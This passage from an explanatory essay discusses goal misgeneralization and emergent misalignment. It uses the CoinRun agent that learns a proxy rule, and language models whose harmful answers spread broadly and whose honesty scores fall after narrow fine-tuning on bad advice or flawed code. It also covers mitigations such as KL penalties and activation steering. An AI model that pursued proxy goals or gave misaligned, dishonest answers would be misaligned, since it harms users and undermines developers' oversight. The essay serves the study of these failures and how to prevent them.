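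The agent could still get through the level, but it often ran past the coin to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle, and the agent again typically ignored it. As an example of the scale of such training, *CoinRun* (2023) used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" both earned the full reward on every one of those levels, so training could not separate the two rules, and another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have helped.

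The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in training, the less often the agent missed it in tests. In the 2022 replication, agents trained with coins placed at random only within the last fifth of the level also collected coins everywhere else.

| Rule the agent might learn | Coin always at the end | Coin somewhere in the last fifth | Coin anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
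| Go to the right-hand end | 10 | Less than 10 on average | Less than 10 on average |
| Go to the last fifth and look for the coin there | 10 | 10 | Less than 10 on average |

The middle column shows that the objective doesn't explain this success either. An agent that looked for coins only in the last fifth would have scored perfectly in training but missed many coins in the test. The agents learned the more general rule even though their training scores didn't require it. The explanation therefore has to include the learner's inductive bias, whether or not the result is welcome.

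The experiment also can't establish that the agent has a "goal." An agent that runs past the coin may be heading for the wall, or it may have learned to keep moving right and jump over obstacles. These two rules would produce different behavior only in a level where the wall was somewhere else. This is another case of underspecification, like the bus company's three rules for its express route.

Someone who knew only the objective would have expected the agent to collect coins. If they had also known where the coins were during training, they could have listed "go to the right" as a possible rule before training started, but they couldn't have said which rule the agent would learn. Adding the data replaces a wrong prediction with a short list of candidates, which helps in deciding what to test.

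### Bad advice that spreads

Such a list is harder to draw up for a language model. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that the models then also gave objectionable answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, which are unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving in harmful ways that the developers of the original model tried to prevent.

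Other teams have since produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives figures for Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
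|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 |
| Score on MASK, a test of honesty | 56.3% | 46.2% |

A model that gave reckless advice about money and sensible answers about everything else would have fitted the fine-tuning examples just as well. The broad change therefore raises the same question as the CoinRun agent, which is why training produced one rule when another also fitted the examples.

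### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

One explanation is that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. A model that learns to give bad advice only about money has to restrict the change in its behaviour to one subject, which it doesn't have to do if it gives bad advice about everything. A toy calculation shows how a model can learn the general solution even if gradient descent has no particular bias towards bad behaviour.

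Suppose fine-tuning can alter two weights. The weight c shifts the model's answers towards recklessness on every subject, and d does so only when the model detects that the subject is money. If f is the strength of that detection, the shift is c + d × f on financial questions and c on all others. Let the financial examples call for a shift of 1. The squared error, halved for convenience, is

½(1 − c − df)²

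Its slope is −(1 − c − df) for c and f times as much for d. If both weights start at zero, d therefore stays f times as large as c throughout training. The error reaches zero when c + f²c = 1, so

c = 1 / (1 + f²)

| Strength of the money signal, f | Shift on financial questions | Shift on all other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

In every row the model fits its examples perfectly, and some of the recklessness spreads. It spreads least when the model already has a strong signal for the subject. If the trainers add questions about cooking and penalise any shift on those, c falls to zero and the model fits its examples through d alone. This narrow solution also fits the original examples, but training on them alone does not favour it.

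Experiments on real models agree with this picture in several respects. For one thing, the broad change can be very simple. Researchers have caused emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which alters a table of weights by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, the adapter has 16,384 adjustable numbers, compared with 67 million in the table. It can change the layer's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Researchers can also cause misalignment without fine-tuning, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations.

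There is a counterpart to the cooking questions as well. Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated ways of fine-tuning that avoid broad misalignment by adding a penalty called the KL divergence to the objective. It measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's. If the old model gave a harmless answer 99% of the time and the new one does so 60% of the time, the penalty is

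0.99 × ln(0.99/0.60) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.40) ≈ 0.46

If the new model still gives the harmless answer 98% of the time, the penalty is only about 0.003.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) kept the objective fixed and varied how the learning rate changed over time in one narrow fine-tuning, hoping to reach a narrower solution. They found no strong run that fitted the examples about as well and behaved better in general. This would be expected if the broad solution is much easier to reach, though a search over one dataset and one kind of setting could easily miss an alternative.

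### Predicting the spread in advance

These results show that the explanation fits the known cases, but it is less clear whether it can predict new ones. In the toy model, anyone who measured f beforehand could calculate how far the recklessness would spread. Nobody has given a comparable formula for a real model, where "easier" is hard to define before training. If researchers call the broad solution easier only because training found it, no result could show the explanation to be wrong.

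The explanation also has to account for cases where the effects of narrow training don't spread. Most fine-tuning is narrow, and a model trained to write better code doesn't usually become kinder. If the explanation is only that general solutions are easier, it predicts broad changes from almost any narrow training. It also needs to specify which solution counts as the general one, and why flawed code belongs with harmful views about society rather than with carelessness or code written by beginners. This presumably depends on what the model learned from its original training text, so a prediction would have to start there.

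Emergent misalignment is uneven, and a model may answer some questions badly and others well. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict detailed alignment scores after it. They also found that the changes fine-tuning made to activations on its own examples overlapped moderately or strongly with the changes it made on the test questions. How the original model represents a question therefore seems to affect how much the new behaviour spreads to that question, as f does in the toy calculation.

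This predicts the effect of fine-tuning in advance, which the objective alone couldn't do. But such a predictor has to be trained on examples of what fine-tuning does, and it uses the activations of a particular model, so someone with only the training code and a description of the data couldn't use it. It also predicts scores on a list of questions and doesn't identify a motive. A model might answer a question badly because it has learned to play a villain, or because it has learned that users want reckless answers. Two such models could score the same on the list and behave quite differently in other situations.

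### What a safety claim requires

Some researchers expect a better theory of inductive bias to help predict behaviour that the objective leaves open. For both the CoinRun agent and the reckless language model, different rules fitted equally well in training, and the network learned one of them. The two-weight calculations show that the equations of training can determine which rule is learned. If theorists could do the same for large networks, developers could identify datasets likely to teach the wrong rule and change them before paying for the training run. Simon and colleagues, who want their theory to support safety work, point out that it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

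Others hold that a safety claim about a particular network requires testing and inspecting that network. One reason is that work in this field, as Simon and colleagues themselves say, emphasises accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that models trained in a certain way give one dangerous answer in 100,000. Over ten million questions, that comes to about 100 dangerous answers, and the theory wouldn't predict which questions would produce them. It also wouldn't predict whether a given model was better or worse than the average model trained that way, and models that differ only in their random seed can disagree on a large share of questions.

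Tests have the opposite weakness. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so if a model passes them all, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less often than that. But this holds only for cases drawn from the same source as the tests. The CoinRun agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the right-hand end, but those tests would not have shown what it does when the coin is elsewhere.

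Inspection can help with cases that nobody has thought to test. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. In the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, researchers found a direction in the original model's activations that corresponded to honesty. Adding this direction to the misaligned model's activations raised its honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both higher than the original model's score. The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%. The researchers could identify and correct part of what had gone wrong, but the model still gave misaligned answers at least a fifth of the time, too often to be safe to use.

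For a claim about one particular model, the second group has the better case at present. No theory yet predicts which of several equally good rules a large network will learn, and even if one did so on average, researchers would still have to check the individual model. The objective and the data are more useful for deciding what to check, as McCoy and colleagues point out about their own work. A language model can receive any text, but testers can run only a finite number of tests, and tests designed for people may miss weaknesses that people don't have. McCoy and colleagues tested decoding the same cipher twice, once into a sensible sentence and once into nonsense, which no school examination would include. They thought of this test because they knew what the model had been trained to do.

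Predicting a network's behavior from how it was trained requires knowing how it was trained. For GPT-4, knowing the broad outline was enough. OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained o1, so McCoy and colleagues had to assume that next-word prediction made up a substantial part of the training.
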